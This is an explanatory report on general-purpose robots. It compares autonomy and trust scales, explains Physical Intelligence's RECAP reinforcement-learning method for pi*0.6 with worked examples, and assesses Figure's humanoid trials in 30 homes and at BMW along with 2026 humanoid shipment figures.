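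In May 2025, Wang and Sun placed the field between L1 and L2. They thought π0.5, for example, had mostly learned to cope with new rooms and had not become much more versatile. Their rating now looks a little low, since the two-armed robot that ran on GPT-6 Astra came closer to L3, where robots are versatile but unreliable.

It is hard to say whether any robot has reached L3, because the levels depend on much more than the range of tasks a robot can do. L3 also requires a full set of senses and some ability to respond in real time, and L5 requires self-awareness and an understanding of social relationships. A robot that could do every chore in every home but had no sense of itself would therefore fall short of L5, even though self-awareness has no obvious bearing on housework. The levels in *A Survey* (2025), a review of robot training in simulation, have a similar problem. They combine autonomy,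 task difficulty, variety of surroundings and social intelligence in one number, though a robot may well be strong in one of these and weak in another.

### How strong is the case for trusting it?

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels, T0 to T5, that grade how well someone can justify the claim that a robot will do its work reliably and at acceptable risk. The paper states that the levels are not a scale of autonomy. Each claim covers a specific robot, set of tasks and setting, so the same robot can have different levels for different tasks or settings.

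At T0, nobody has established any such claim. A polished video belongs here if its makers don't disclose the failures, resets or human help. At T1, the robot does narrow, mostly predefined work under continuous human supervision, with independent limits on its speed, force and workspace. T2 covers selected skills that the system monitors as it runs, with a person ready to step in. At T3, the robot is responsible for a whole task under tested conditions, and must detect when it is approaching the limits of what it can handle and ask for help in time. A T4 robot can deal with foreseeable failures without immediate human help. At T5, the claim remains justified as the software, tasks and surroundings change, because the people responsible keep checking it.

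The assessment covers capability, remaining risk, engineering safeguards, evidence, and management after deployment. A robot's level cannot be higher than its weakest safety-critical area allows. A 99% success rate therefore does not raise a robot's level if nobody has tested what happens when a camera fails. According to the paper, a robot with a very general model might reach only T1 or T2, while a narrow industrial system could support a T4 claim after extensive testing.

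This seems a sensible way to think about trust, but nobody can use it to certify a robot yet, because the paper leaves the numerical thresholds to future standards for each field. Without them, two assessors could easily disagree about whether a warehouse robot is at T2 or T3.

Learning makes trust harder to maintain, because evidence about last month's policy may not apply to this month's. Kolhar (2026), a test engineer at Figure, addresses this problem in *We know how to build smarter robots* with five levels. They run from teleoperation (0) and imitation of demonstrations (1) up to robots that keep learning by trial and error in their surroundings (4), where engineers can no longer list every case to test. The levels are useful for choosing tests but misleading as a measure of ability. A robot that taught itself a single trick could be at Level 4, while a model that has learned hundreds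 of chores from demonstrations would be at Level 1.

*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, gives each robot an autonomy level from A0 (teleoperated) to A5 (unrestricted) and a separate class for how much physical contact with people its work involves. A robot that physically assists someone can go no higher than A2 and needs live supervision. The proposal also caps the autonomy of robots whose behaviour may drift as they learn between checks. It offers no route to approval at A5, on the grounds that the available evidence can't yet support such approval.

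### Three machines on five scales

The table places three hypothetical machines on each scale. The welding arm follows a script in a fenced cell. The humanoid moves warehouse bins while a remote operator chooses every movement. The third loads a dishwasher on command in a kitchen where its developers trained it, and someone has to watch it. Neither the third machine nor the humanoid has had a safety assessment.

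| Scale | Scripted welding arm | Teleoperated humanoid | "Load the dishwasher" robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, by analogy | Arguably 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | 0 | A Level 3 task, but no autonomy | 3, if it is reliable and cheap enough |
| FAI | Non-autonomous | Non-autonomous | High-autonomy |
| Wang and Sun | Below L1, since it can't adapt | None, since a person does the thinking | L2 |
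| *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* | T1, or higher with extensive testing | T0 | T0 |

A more autonomous robot is not necessarily more trustworthy. The dishwasher robot is in FAI's top tier but at T0, while the welding arm is in the bottom tier and has the strongest case for trust. That case is strong partly because the arm's lack of autonomy makes it predictable, so engineers can test nearly everything it will do.

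Autonomy is also separate from generality. The dishwasher robot plans its own actions but may only be able to load dishwashers. The humanoid could do dozens of jobs with a skilled operator and still have no autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* reports a similar argument about software agents, that designers can set their autonomy independently of their capability. For instance, designers could require a person to approve every step a very capable robot takes.

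Being able to do many tasks doesn't make a robot trustworthy either. Evidence that it loads dishwashers safely doesn't show that it can safely carry a pan of hot oil, so each new chore requires more testing. This is a problem for general-purpose robots, whose main appeal is that they can do jobs nobody planned for.

These placements can change even if the hardware stays the same. If the humanoid's owner replaces the operator with software that recognises bins and chooses among stored routines, the robot moves up to low autonomy. If the owner then installs a model that can work out how to "clear this bench", it moves up to high autonomy. Its trust level doesn't rise with it, because months of safe work under an operator provide little evidence about the new model. The hardware still sets limits. FAI notes that many traditional industrial robots have closed controllers that make it difficult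 to add outside software, and that high-autonomy systems need powerful graphics processors.

Legislators therefore have to decide whether a rule should apply to the machine, the software or the two together, and FAI offers wording for each. A law on robots "operating under a high-autonomy control system" would cover the humanoid only while it plans its own actions. A law on robots capable of running such a system would cover it even with an operator in control, and a law on the software would apply before anyone installed it. The first option targets the behaviour most directly but could be difficult to enforce, because if the humanoid called an operator whenever it got stuck, it might move in and out of the law's scope several times while clearing one bench.

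## A robot model that learns from its own work: π*0.6

π∗0.6 (pronounced "pi star 0.6") is a vision-language-action model that learned partly from its own attempts to make coffee, fold laundry and assemble boxes. Physical Intelligence described it in November 2025 in a preprint, *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). A revised version, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), appeared at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026.

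The training method is called RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". RL is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for good results rather than only by copying examples.

### Why imitation stalls

Demonstrations seldom show how to recover from an error, so a policy that only copies them tends to follow a small error with a bigger one. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement of π*0.6 (2025), it is easy to get a robot to succeed half the time with demonstrations alone, but very hard to get it to succeed every time or work as fast as a person.

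Long tasks make this worse. If the policy got each step of a 20-step task right 97% of the time (an invented figure), it would complete the whole task only 54% of the time, even if an error at one step didn't make the next error more likely.

Imitation also limits a policy to doing about as well as the people it copies, in both speed and success rate. When Amin and colleagues trained a policy on good demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts, it usually succeeded but was slow.

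The robot's own attempts are an obvious source of further training data because they contain the errors it makes. But if the policy simply copied them, it would learn to repeat those errors.

Coaching solves part of this problem. An expert watches the robot, takes over by teleoperation when something goes wrong, and shows it how to recover. This gives the policy examples from situations it actually encounters. However, people don't always step in at the right moment, taking over is disruptive, and corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as overall speed.

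For the rest, the policy has to learn from how its attempts turned out, but it can't tell what went wrong from the outcome alone. To make espresso, for example, the robot has to lock a portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) into the machine. If it can't, it may have made the mistake earlier, by gripping the handle at the wrong angle. Researchers call the problem of working out which actions caused a result "credit assignment".

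### RECAP step by step

Before the robot practices, the company trains the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. It then fine-tunes the policy on demonstrations of one target task, such as making espresso, so that the robot succeeds often enough to learn from its attempts. RECAP then repeats a cycle of five steps.

The robot tries the task many times while its weights stay fixed. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert stands by to correct the robot. One dataset holds all of these recordings along with the demonstrations.

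**Train a value function.** This is a separate, smaller network that looks at the camera images and the instruction and estimates how well the attempt will go from that point on. Its training depends on a reward $r_t$ for each time step $t$ of an attempt that ends at step $T$:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt failed} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

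Each step subtracts one point from the reward, so faster is better. The penalty for failure, $C_{\text{fail}}$, is large, so failing is much worse than being slow. The value $V(o_t, \ell)$ is the total reward that the network predicts from step $t$ onwards, given the observation $o_t$ and the instruction $\ell$. When success is certain, the value is minus the number of steps left.

**Compute each action's advantage.** The advantage measures whether things went better or worse than expected after the robot acted:

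$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}, \ell) - V(o_t, \ell)$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps to look ahead. Amin and colleagues set it to 50 for learning from practice, which is about a second if each step is one of the 50 commands that the arms receive per second. If the robot makes ordinary progress, it ends those 50 steps 50 steps closer to finishing, so the advantage is about zero. In one laundry recording, the robot's left arm swung up and crumpled a shirt it had already folded, and the value function correctly gave that stretch a negative advantage. RECAP uses these advantages to assign credit, since a bad grip lowers the value function's estimate well before the attempt fails.

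**Label the actions.** An action gets the label "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold $\epsilon_\ell$, and "negative" otherwise. The threshold varies by task, but the company usually set it so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, it raised the threshold until only about 10% did. Actions from human corrections count as positive whatever the value function estimates. This assumes the expert was right, which Amin and colleagues acknowledge isn't always true.

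**Train the policy with the labels.** The policy receives the label as a few extra words of text next to the instruction, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I_t, o_t, \ell)\big]$$

where $a_t$ is the recorded action and $I_t$ is its label. Both terms get smaller as the policy gives the recorded action a higher probability, without the label in one term and with it in the other. The number $\alpha$ balances the two. In practice, the company left the label out at random 30% of the time, which has a similar effect.

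Bad attempts therefore stay in the training data. The policy learns which movements go with the "negative" label and which with "positive", and when the robot goes back to work, the software always gives the policy the "positive" label. The value function isn't needed at that stage, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

Each new round starts from the original pretrained networks and uses all the data collected for the task so far. Amin and colleagues found that this stopped the policy from drifting over several rounds.

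### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot is about to pick up a portafilter, and the value function estimates that it needs 400 more steps to serve the coffee, so the value is −400. The table shows three attempts from this position, with a threshold of +10.

| Grip | Value 50 steps later | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | −320 | −50 − 320 + 400 = +30 | Positive |
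| Slightly off | −352 | −50 − 352 + 400 = −2 | Negative |
| Crooked | −420 | −50 − 420 + 400 = −70 | Negative |

The square grip saved 30 steps compared with the value function's prediction. The crooked grip left the robot further from finishing than when it started, although nothing had visibly failed yet.

Now suppose that the robot gripped the handle squarely in 30% of all the recorded attempts. Of those square grips, 80% earned a positive label, compared with 10% of the other grips. Among the positive examples, the share of square grips is then

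$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.77$$

A policy that had learned these proportions perfectly would grip squarely 77% of the time when given the positive label, up from 30%. It would do better than the average of its training data using only movements found in those data.

The effect can be made stronger. In the general form of the method, the improved policy is

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o, \ell) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o, \ell)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o, \ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o, \ell)}\right)^{\beta}$$

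where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ describes the behaviour in the recordings, $I$ is the positive label and $\beta$ sets how strongly the label counts. With $\beta = 1$, the company's default, this reduces to the calculation above. With $\beta = 2$, the square grip would rise to about 96%. Amin and colleagues warn that high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive, so they mostly adjusted the threshold instead.

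If the training data had contained no square grips on the handle, the robot couldn't have learned that grip from the labels. RECAP relies on chance variation in the robot's movements and on human corrections to find better ways of doing a task. Amin and colleagues call this approach to exploration "relatively naïve".

### Espresso, laundry and boxes

The company tested RECAP on two fixed arms with simple grippers and three cameras. People judged each attempt against several quality criteria. The company reported the success rate and the throughput, which is the number of successful attempts per hour. Throughput rises when the robot fails less often or works faster.

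The most useful baseline is the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations of the task, before any practice. The difference between it and the final model shows what the robot's attempts and the corrections added. Amin and colleagues also compared the final model with π0.5 and π0.6 without fine-tuning for the task, but a gain over those could come from the extra demonstrations, the practice, or both.

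| Task | Time limit | Practice data | Results after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 autonomous attempts, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; success rate in the 90s |
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 autonomous attempts | Throughput up by 50%; success rate in the 90s |
| Varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | 450 autonomous attempts, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; success rate below 90% |
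| Box assembly | 600 seconds | Two rounds, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

For the espresso task, the robot had to grind the beans, press down the grounds, lock in the portafilter, fetch a cup, extract the coffee and serve it. Spilling the coffee or dropping the portafilter counted as a failure. Amin and colleagues report that practice cut the failure rate on espresso and varied laundry by about half. Physical Intelligence claimed more for espresso in its announcement, saying that the success rate more than doubled, but the paper's claim is safer to rely on. The two claims can't both be true for the same baseline. If failures halved and the final success rate was a little over 90%, the robot must have started at around 80%, which is too high to double.

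The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, according to the paper. The announcement gives the times as 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, which is 18 hours, so the longer period may have included breaks. Either way, the run shows that the system can keep going through a working day. The run is weaker evidence of reliability, because a robot can spoil one drink and carry on with the next.

The varied laundry included 11 types of item, from socks to jeans. The company measured success on the button-up shirt because it was among the hardest. Outside the measured trials, the robot folded 50 items it had never encountered, in an unfamiliar home, and worked for over two hours without interruption. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one home, and Figure's humanoids have since had mixed results in a larger set of unfamiliar homes.

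Another laundry experiment tested whether practice could remove a specific mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute this entirely to the robot's own attempts. However, the preprint's appendix lists 658 correction episodes among the experiment's data, so it isn't clear that the robot improved without human help.

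The robot assembled boxes in a factory that packs chocolates. In one continuous run, it assembled and labelled 59 boxes that the factory used. Throughput fell after the first round of practice before improving in the second. Most of the remaining failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

A success rate of around 90% is still low for unsupervised industrial work. Some warehouse arms that picked items correctly 99% of the time failed too often to pay for themselves. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because a box that takes too long is less disruptive than a jammed conveyor belt.

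Amin and colleagues also tested whether the labels mattered by training on the same laundry data with two other reinforcement learning methods. They tried PPO, which is widely used, and AWR, which copies all the recorded actions but gives more weight to the good ones. Neither improved much on the policy trained from demonstrations, and AWR's policy was slow. This supports using labels when a robot learns from stored recordings. It isn't a fair test of PPO in general, because PPO works best with a steady supply of new attempts, which are hard to get from real robots.

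### Where the learning happens and who does the work

RECAP fits one of the three meanings of "learning in deployment", retraining at the developer. The company collects a batch of attempts, retrains the model on its own computers, installs the new version and then collects more. A round of fine-tuning takes about 200 hours on average on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, with a range of 20 to 520 hours. On eight H100s, the average round would take about a day. Each update is a distinct version from a known developer, which should make it easier to decide who is liable if the robot causes harm.

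The method still needs a lot of human work. People demonstrate each task, judge every attempt and put everything back in place before the next one. Experts also stepped in during 51% of the recorded practice attempts at espresso, 39% of those with varied laundry and 38% of those with boxes. Only the T-shirt and shorts task had no corrections. The robot was already nearly as fast as the experts at that task, and they found it hard to correct the robot.

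The word "deployment" therefore overstates much of this practice, which is closer to training with a supervisor present than to a robot learning alone in a customer's home. Physical Intelligence's commercial service for other developers also updates weights centrally.

### Tests by other teams

The 96-robot trial in *Learning from Fleet Experience* included an outside test of RECAP. The team wrote its own version of RECAP and ran it for one round on five tasks, including folding clothes and assembling a stool. All the methods compared started from the same policies, which averaged a success rate of 81%. RECAP raised this to about 86%, and the team's own method, which concentrates on successful recordings that resemble recent failures, raised it to 97%.

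On the longest task, packaging a phone, the success rate fell from 79% before practice to 75% with RECAP. With 120 trials for each policy, that drop could easily be due to chance, but there was clearly no large gain.

The comparison probably understates what RECAP can do. The team used the older π0, which wasn't pretrained on advantage labels, and stopped after one round. The company's own box-assembly robot didn't improve its throughput until the second round. The team also had an interest in showing that its own method was better. Still, the results suggest that RECAP's large gains depend on the base model and the task.

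Another experiment in the same paper shows that training a policy on robots' successful attempts can make it worse. Sixteen robots practised packaging phones, and people removed the failed attempts. When the policy copied successes chosen at random, its success rate fell from 79% to 64%. When training concentrated on the successes most relevant to recent failures, the rate rose to 87%.

*Learning While Deploying* describes 16 two-armed robots that shared one policy for eight tasks. The policy learned from the robots' own attempts and from human interventions, and reached an average success rate of 95%. It improved most on tasks that took several minutes, where small errors have more time to build up.

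There is now good evidence from several teams that robots can get better at a task by practising it.

### Does practice at one task help with others?

The π*0.6 experiments don't answer this question, because the company trained a separate specialist model for each task and tested it on that task in the same setting. A robot that gets better at making espresso this way becomes more reliable, but not more general.

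Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested whether the gains can spread. The team came mostly from universities, although one member also works at Physical Intelligence. They let a general policy practise a set of tasks and then tested it on tasks that it hadn't practised, including in MolmoSpaces, a collection of simulated environments. They compared three ways of learning:

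- The policy copies only its successful attempts.
- The policy stays fixed and proposes several actions, and a critic (a network that scores possible actions) picks the best one.
- The critic's scores are used to retrain the policy itself.

All three methods improved performance on unpractised tasks somewhat when the practice was varied enough. The two methods with a critic helped much more than copying did, and retraining the policy worked best. Both the number and the variety of practice tasks mattered. It was especially important that the tasks required different strategies, so practising with twenty kinds of cup would presumably help less than practising with cups, drawers and cloths.

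This result is promising for RECAP but not conclusive. RECAP's value function serves a similar purpose to a critic, but it rates situations rather than actions, so it can evaluate an action only from the situation that follows. Korniak and colleagues didn't test RECAP, and they stress that the new tasks have to be related to the practised ones.

For π0.7, in April 2026, Physical Intelligence instead trained one general model on many kinds of data, including recordings from the π∗0.6 specialists' practice. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that this model matched the specialists' success rates on the espresso, laundry and box tasks, and sometimes had higher throughput.

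*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns from good and bad attempts in much the same way as π∗0.6, but with more detailed labels. These record an attempt's length, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in a given stretch. At work, the robot can then be asked for a fast, high-quality attempt.

This shows that a general model can learn what specialist models learned through practice, so a company doesn't need to maintain a separate model for each chore. The comparison covered only tasks that the specialists had practised, so it doesn't show whether practising making espresso made the model better at peeling vegetables.

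People can also teach π0.7 by talking to it, as the company did when it coached the model through loading the air fryer. The company then used the instructions from several sessions to train a high-level policy, a model that outputs the robot's next instruction. After that, the robot could do the task without a coach, and nobody had to demonstrate it by teleoperation. The developer still updated the weights, but the teaching took much less specialised work.

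In March 2026, Physical Intelligence introduced Multi-Scale Embodied Memory (MEM), which gives its robots a memory for tasks that last longer than ten minutes. MEM keeps a short video record of recent events and longer-term text notes, for example that the robot has already wiped the counter. π0.7 uses the same kind of video memory.

One purpose of MEM is to stop the robot from repeating mistakes. If it has pulled at the hinged side of a fridge door, it can remember this and try the other side. Learning through memory takes effect immediately but doesn't reach other robots unless someone copies the memory or retrains the model. Memory can also make a robot perform worse. In smooth demonstrations, for instance, each movement usually continues the one before, so a policy that can see its own recent movements may learn to continue them regardless of what is in front of it.

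In *VLRLA* (2026), the robot keeps a record of its earlier attempts and their rewards, and its policy uses this record to choose the next actions. In simulation and on real robots, success rates rose as the record grew, including on difficult tasks that were not in the training data.

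## Figure's humanoids in unfamiliar homes and at a BMW plant

A general-purpose robot has to work in places it has never been, and to be worth its price it has to keep working for months. The Californian company Figure, which Brett Adcock founded in 2022, has tested its humanoids for variety and endurance separately. In September 2026, its current model, Figure 03, did three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes. The year before, Figure 02 did a single job at a BMW plant.

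### Three chores in 30 homes

Adcock (2026) announced the home trials on 17 September, with four hours of video and a link to Figure's report, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. Figure had rented the homes, all in the San Francisco Bay Area. Helix 2.5 is the learned model that controls the robot, which is 173 cm tall and has a camera in each palm.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes strict rules for the trials. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with a minute for each. It had three minutes to fold each towel so that the corners met within an inch. To make a bed, it had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and smooth the fabric. It got no credit for doing part of a job, and a trial counted as a failure if anyone stepped in for safety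 reasons.

PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), an article from a Korean developer community, reproduces the counts from Figure's report. "Index" is Figure's dataset of human behaviour.

| Chore | Helix 2.5, pretrained on Index | Same model without Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding four towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
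| Making a bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All trials | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the last figure as 9%, but the counts come to 8%.

Index consists of videos that members of the public record of themselves and upload through an app. Figure's *Introducing Index* put the total at over 16 million. Fox's *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (2026) reported that more than 90,000 people were contributing each week by October 2026. Helix 2.5 was trained first on these videos, and then on a smaller set of data about each chore. The comparison model had the same design and chore data but wasn't trained on the videos. The gap between 8% and 56% is too large to be luck, so the videos helped.

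The comparison model was a weak baseline, though, because it started from random weights rather than from a vision-language model, which is the usual starting point and the one Figure used for the previous version, Helix 02. The experiment therefore shows that learning from videos of people is far better than no pretraining, but not that it is better than starting from a vision-language model.

Helix 02 needed training data from the place where the robot would work. Helix 2.5 was trained on half as much chore data and did as well in the 30 new homes as Helix 02 had done at a single site it was trained for, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A company that had to collect data in every customer's bedroom before its robot could make the bed would struggle to sell many robots.

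### What was new to the robot

Figure calls its result "zero-shot generalisation". "Zero-shot" means that a model succeeds at something without any training examples of it, and in these trials the term applies to the homes and the objects. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes. It also set aside the test toys, towels and bedding beforehand, then used an AI model and human reviewers to check that none of them appeared in the chore data.

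Figure had already fine-tuned Helix 2.5 on each chore, such as making beds or folding towels, with data from other places. PyTorchKR points out that this produced three separate versions of the model, one per chore, and that each stayed fixed across all the homes.

The trials are therefore good evidence that a skill can carry over from one home to another, but almost no evidence about whether the robot could do a fourth chore. A person who can make a bed in an unfamiliar house can also hang up a coat there without special training, but nobody asked Figure 03 to do that. The two-armed robot that ran on GPT-6 Astra faced a test closer to this harder one, since OpenAI had not designed the model to control robots.

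It is also unclear how much bed-making Helix 2.5 had already learned from the videos. 爱范儿 reports that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data, but even a small percentage of Index could be a lot of training material. Index is growing by about 35 minutes of recording every second, or roughly 350,000 hours a week. If Figure had trained on one week's worth, 1.9% would be about 6,700 hours of a single chore. That is two-thirds as much as all the robot data behind π0, although videos of people aren't equivalent to robot data.

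Halving the chore data still matters for generality. A robot becomes more general-purpose as new chores get easier to add, and Figure seems to have made them easier to add. As Salvador notes, Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

### Why long chores fail

The 56% partly reflects the same build-up of errors that holds back imitation on long tasks. For a chore of $n$ steps, each done correctly with probability $p$, the chance of completing the whole chore is

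$$P = p^n$$

provided that a failure at any step ruins the chore and that the steps are independent. With ten steps, 95% reliability per step gives $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, and 99% gives about 0.90. Working backwards, a 56% success rate on a ten-step chore implies about 94% per step.

The same calculation changes the ranking of Figure's three chores. Tidying had the lowest success rate, at 40%, but it involved about 14 toys, which implies that the robot handled each toy correctly almost 94% of the time. The equivalent rate is 89% for each towel and about 91% for each part of a bed, counting two pillows and two duvet corners. So toys were probably the easiest objects to handle, and the robot failed at tidying most often because there were so many of them.

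These are averages, and real failures aren't spread evenly across homes. If the robot had succeeded every time in 17 of the homes and never in the other 13, the overall rate would have been about 57%, close to the actual result. The distribution matters because a low success rate in every home would call for better grasping, while failures concentrated in a few homes might have a specific cause, such as a bed pushed against a wall.

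Robots can also retry. In one video, Figure 03 missed the last toy, changed its angle and picked it up, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). If a grasp works 80% of the time and the robot notices each miss and tries once more, that step succeeds 96% of the time. But retrying takes time, and Figure 03 already needed over five minutes to fold four towels.

To finish a ten-step chore 99% of the time, the robot would need about 99.9% reliability per step, which means cutting its errors from roughly one step in 18 to one in 1,000. Practice roughly halved π*0.6's failures on espresso, but this would require a much larger reduction.

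### One job at BMW

At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure 02 did a job that hardly varied. It took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. Over ten months in 2025 it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours and helped make more than 30,000 X3 cars, according to BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026).

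Those totals come to about 72 parts an hour. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* explains that the robot loaded three parts in each cycle. It therefore averaged 24 cycles an hour, or one every two and a half minutes. The requirement was 84 seconds, but the robot wasn't necessarily slow. Ninety thousand parts at three per cycle is 30,000 cycles, which matches the number of cars, so it may have loaded one set per car and spent the rest of the time waiting for the line. Its contribution to each car was apparently to load about three metal parts.

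The ten months (11 by Figure's count) included a lot of preparation. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of five-day weeks. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots took part, so if the total combines their hours, each ran for fewer than 1,250.

Figure also wanted the robot to place all three parts correctly in over 99% of cycles and to finish each shift without a person pausing or resetting it. Its account of the pilot gives no results for either target. BMW describes the robot as reliable and precise, which is encouraging, but buyers would want the numbers. Even a 99% success rate would leave two or three bad loads in a 240-cycle shift.

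Figure does disclose that the forearm broke most often. Motors, wiring and electronics share a tight space there, and they get hot. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for Figure 03 and removed a circuit board and the moving cables. Other makers also worry about cables wearing out. Reflex, a humanoid company in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, the Hindustan Times reports. A home trial lasting a few minutes is unlikely to reveal that a cable fails after a million bends.

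BMW also had to adapt the plant. It added barriers and partitions and improved the 5G coverage in the hall. BMW Group says it was essential to involve the people responsible for IT, workplace safety, production processes and logistics early on. The company chose the body shop, where cars' metal shells are made, because it was already highly automated and the staff were used to new machines. Figure 02 learned its movements in a test environment before it joined the line, and BMW found that the transfer went faster than expected. These preparations were sensible, but they make the BMW deployment very different from a test in which a robot is sent into a rented house and toys are thrown around.

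### Is a robot with one job general-purpose?

A humanoid that only loads sheet metal could still be general-purpose, just as a computer that only runs a shop's till is. But Figure 02 was used as a special-purpose machine at the BMW plant, so evidence that it could do other work has to come from elsewhere.

A better indication would be how quickly BMW could move a robot from one job to another. The follow-up project doesn't quite show this, because both the robot and the job changed. In June 2026, BMW Group (2026) announced that Figure 03 would start work in logistics at Spartanburg. The robot picks unsorted parts out of large containers and places them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. This requires more recognition and judgement than loading a fixture. According to BMWBlog's *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (2026), BMW is testing whether such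 work can justify using humanoids permanently in logistics.

Figure 03 has a better claim to generality than its predecessor because robots of the same design now fold towels in homes and sort parts in a factory. BMW's pilot in Leipzig may eventually be more informative. The company is testing AEON, Hexagon's wheeled humanoid, in battery assembly and component production to learn which jobs suit it.

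Agility Robotics' Digit, by comparison, is best known for carrying totes, the plastic bins that warehouses use to move goods. Because totes come in a few standard shapes, Digit can move thousands of different products without having to recognise or grasp any of them. This is a clever way to make a humanoid useful early, but it removes most of the variety that a general-purpose robot is supposed to handle.

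### What most humanoids do in 2026

Few humanoids do either household or factory work. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier, and expects over 50,000 for the full year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. Nobody knows the exact number. Alongside Counterpoint's count, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a count of 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. The counts may differ partly because definitions of a humanoid differ. Unitree, for instance, objects to its rival AgiBot counting wheeled robots as humanoids.

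Xataka's *Los envíos de robots humanoides se han triplicado* gives Counterpoint's breakdown of the humanoids by use: 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to data production and research, 19% to guiding people in public places, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics. Manufacturing and logistics together received about 3,900 humanoids in six months, while factories worldwide install more than 600,000 industrial robots of all kinds in a year.

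Smart Analytics Global attributes more than 70% of shipments to "industrial and commercial applications", the Hindustan Times reports. This may not conflict with Counterpoint's breakdown, because renting out a robot to dance at a shopping centre is arguably a commercial application. If entertainment and guiding count as commercial, Counterpoint's figures for everything except data and research add up to just over 70%.

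The popularity of entertainment makes humanoids look more capable than they are. Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem. A developer can rehearse a backflip millions of times in simulation, where attempts are fast and cheap, and the result transfers well if the simulation closely matches reality. The robot is then like a gymnast performing a memorised routine blindfolded. It performs well until an obstacle, such as a kerb or a small child, gets in the way.

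Figure also put on a show of this sort. Fox reports that the company retired most of its Figure 02 robots by having them jump into a furnace of molten steel, and that it trained a new model for the jump using stunt performers' movements as a reference. The jump showed good whole-body control, but it isn't evidence that the robots could do household tasks such as making a bed.

Some humanoids do work in factories. 杨 (2026) reports in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* that groups of AgiBot's G2 robots work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. Counterpoint expects industrial and service work to overtake entertainment and research within five years. That seems plausible, but a rise in factory shipments would show that humanoids had become useful, not necessarily general-purpose, because they could become useful one narrow job at a time.

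### What an independent test would need

Figure chose the homes, chores and scoring rules for its own trials. The rules were good, and an outside tester could keep most of them, including held-out objects, no partial credit and a fixed model. The biggest change would be for the tester to choose the chores, keep them secret until the developer has frozen the software, and include several different kinds, such as pouring a liquid, using a tool and packing a fragile object. The same version of the model should attempt every chore, because using a different version for each would test several specialized models rather than one general-purpose model.

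The tester would also need to search the training data for each chore, to avoid the kind of doubt raised about π0.7 and the air fryer. The size of Index would make this search difficult.

A robot that fails at an unfamiliar chore might still be general-purpose if it can learn the chore quickly. So the test should have a second stage, in which the developer gives the robot a fixed amount of demonstrations or coaching and the tester measures how much its success rate rises. The tester should then repeat the old chores to check whether the robot has become worse at them. Throughout the test, the tester must count any human help, including resets and remote control.

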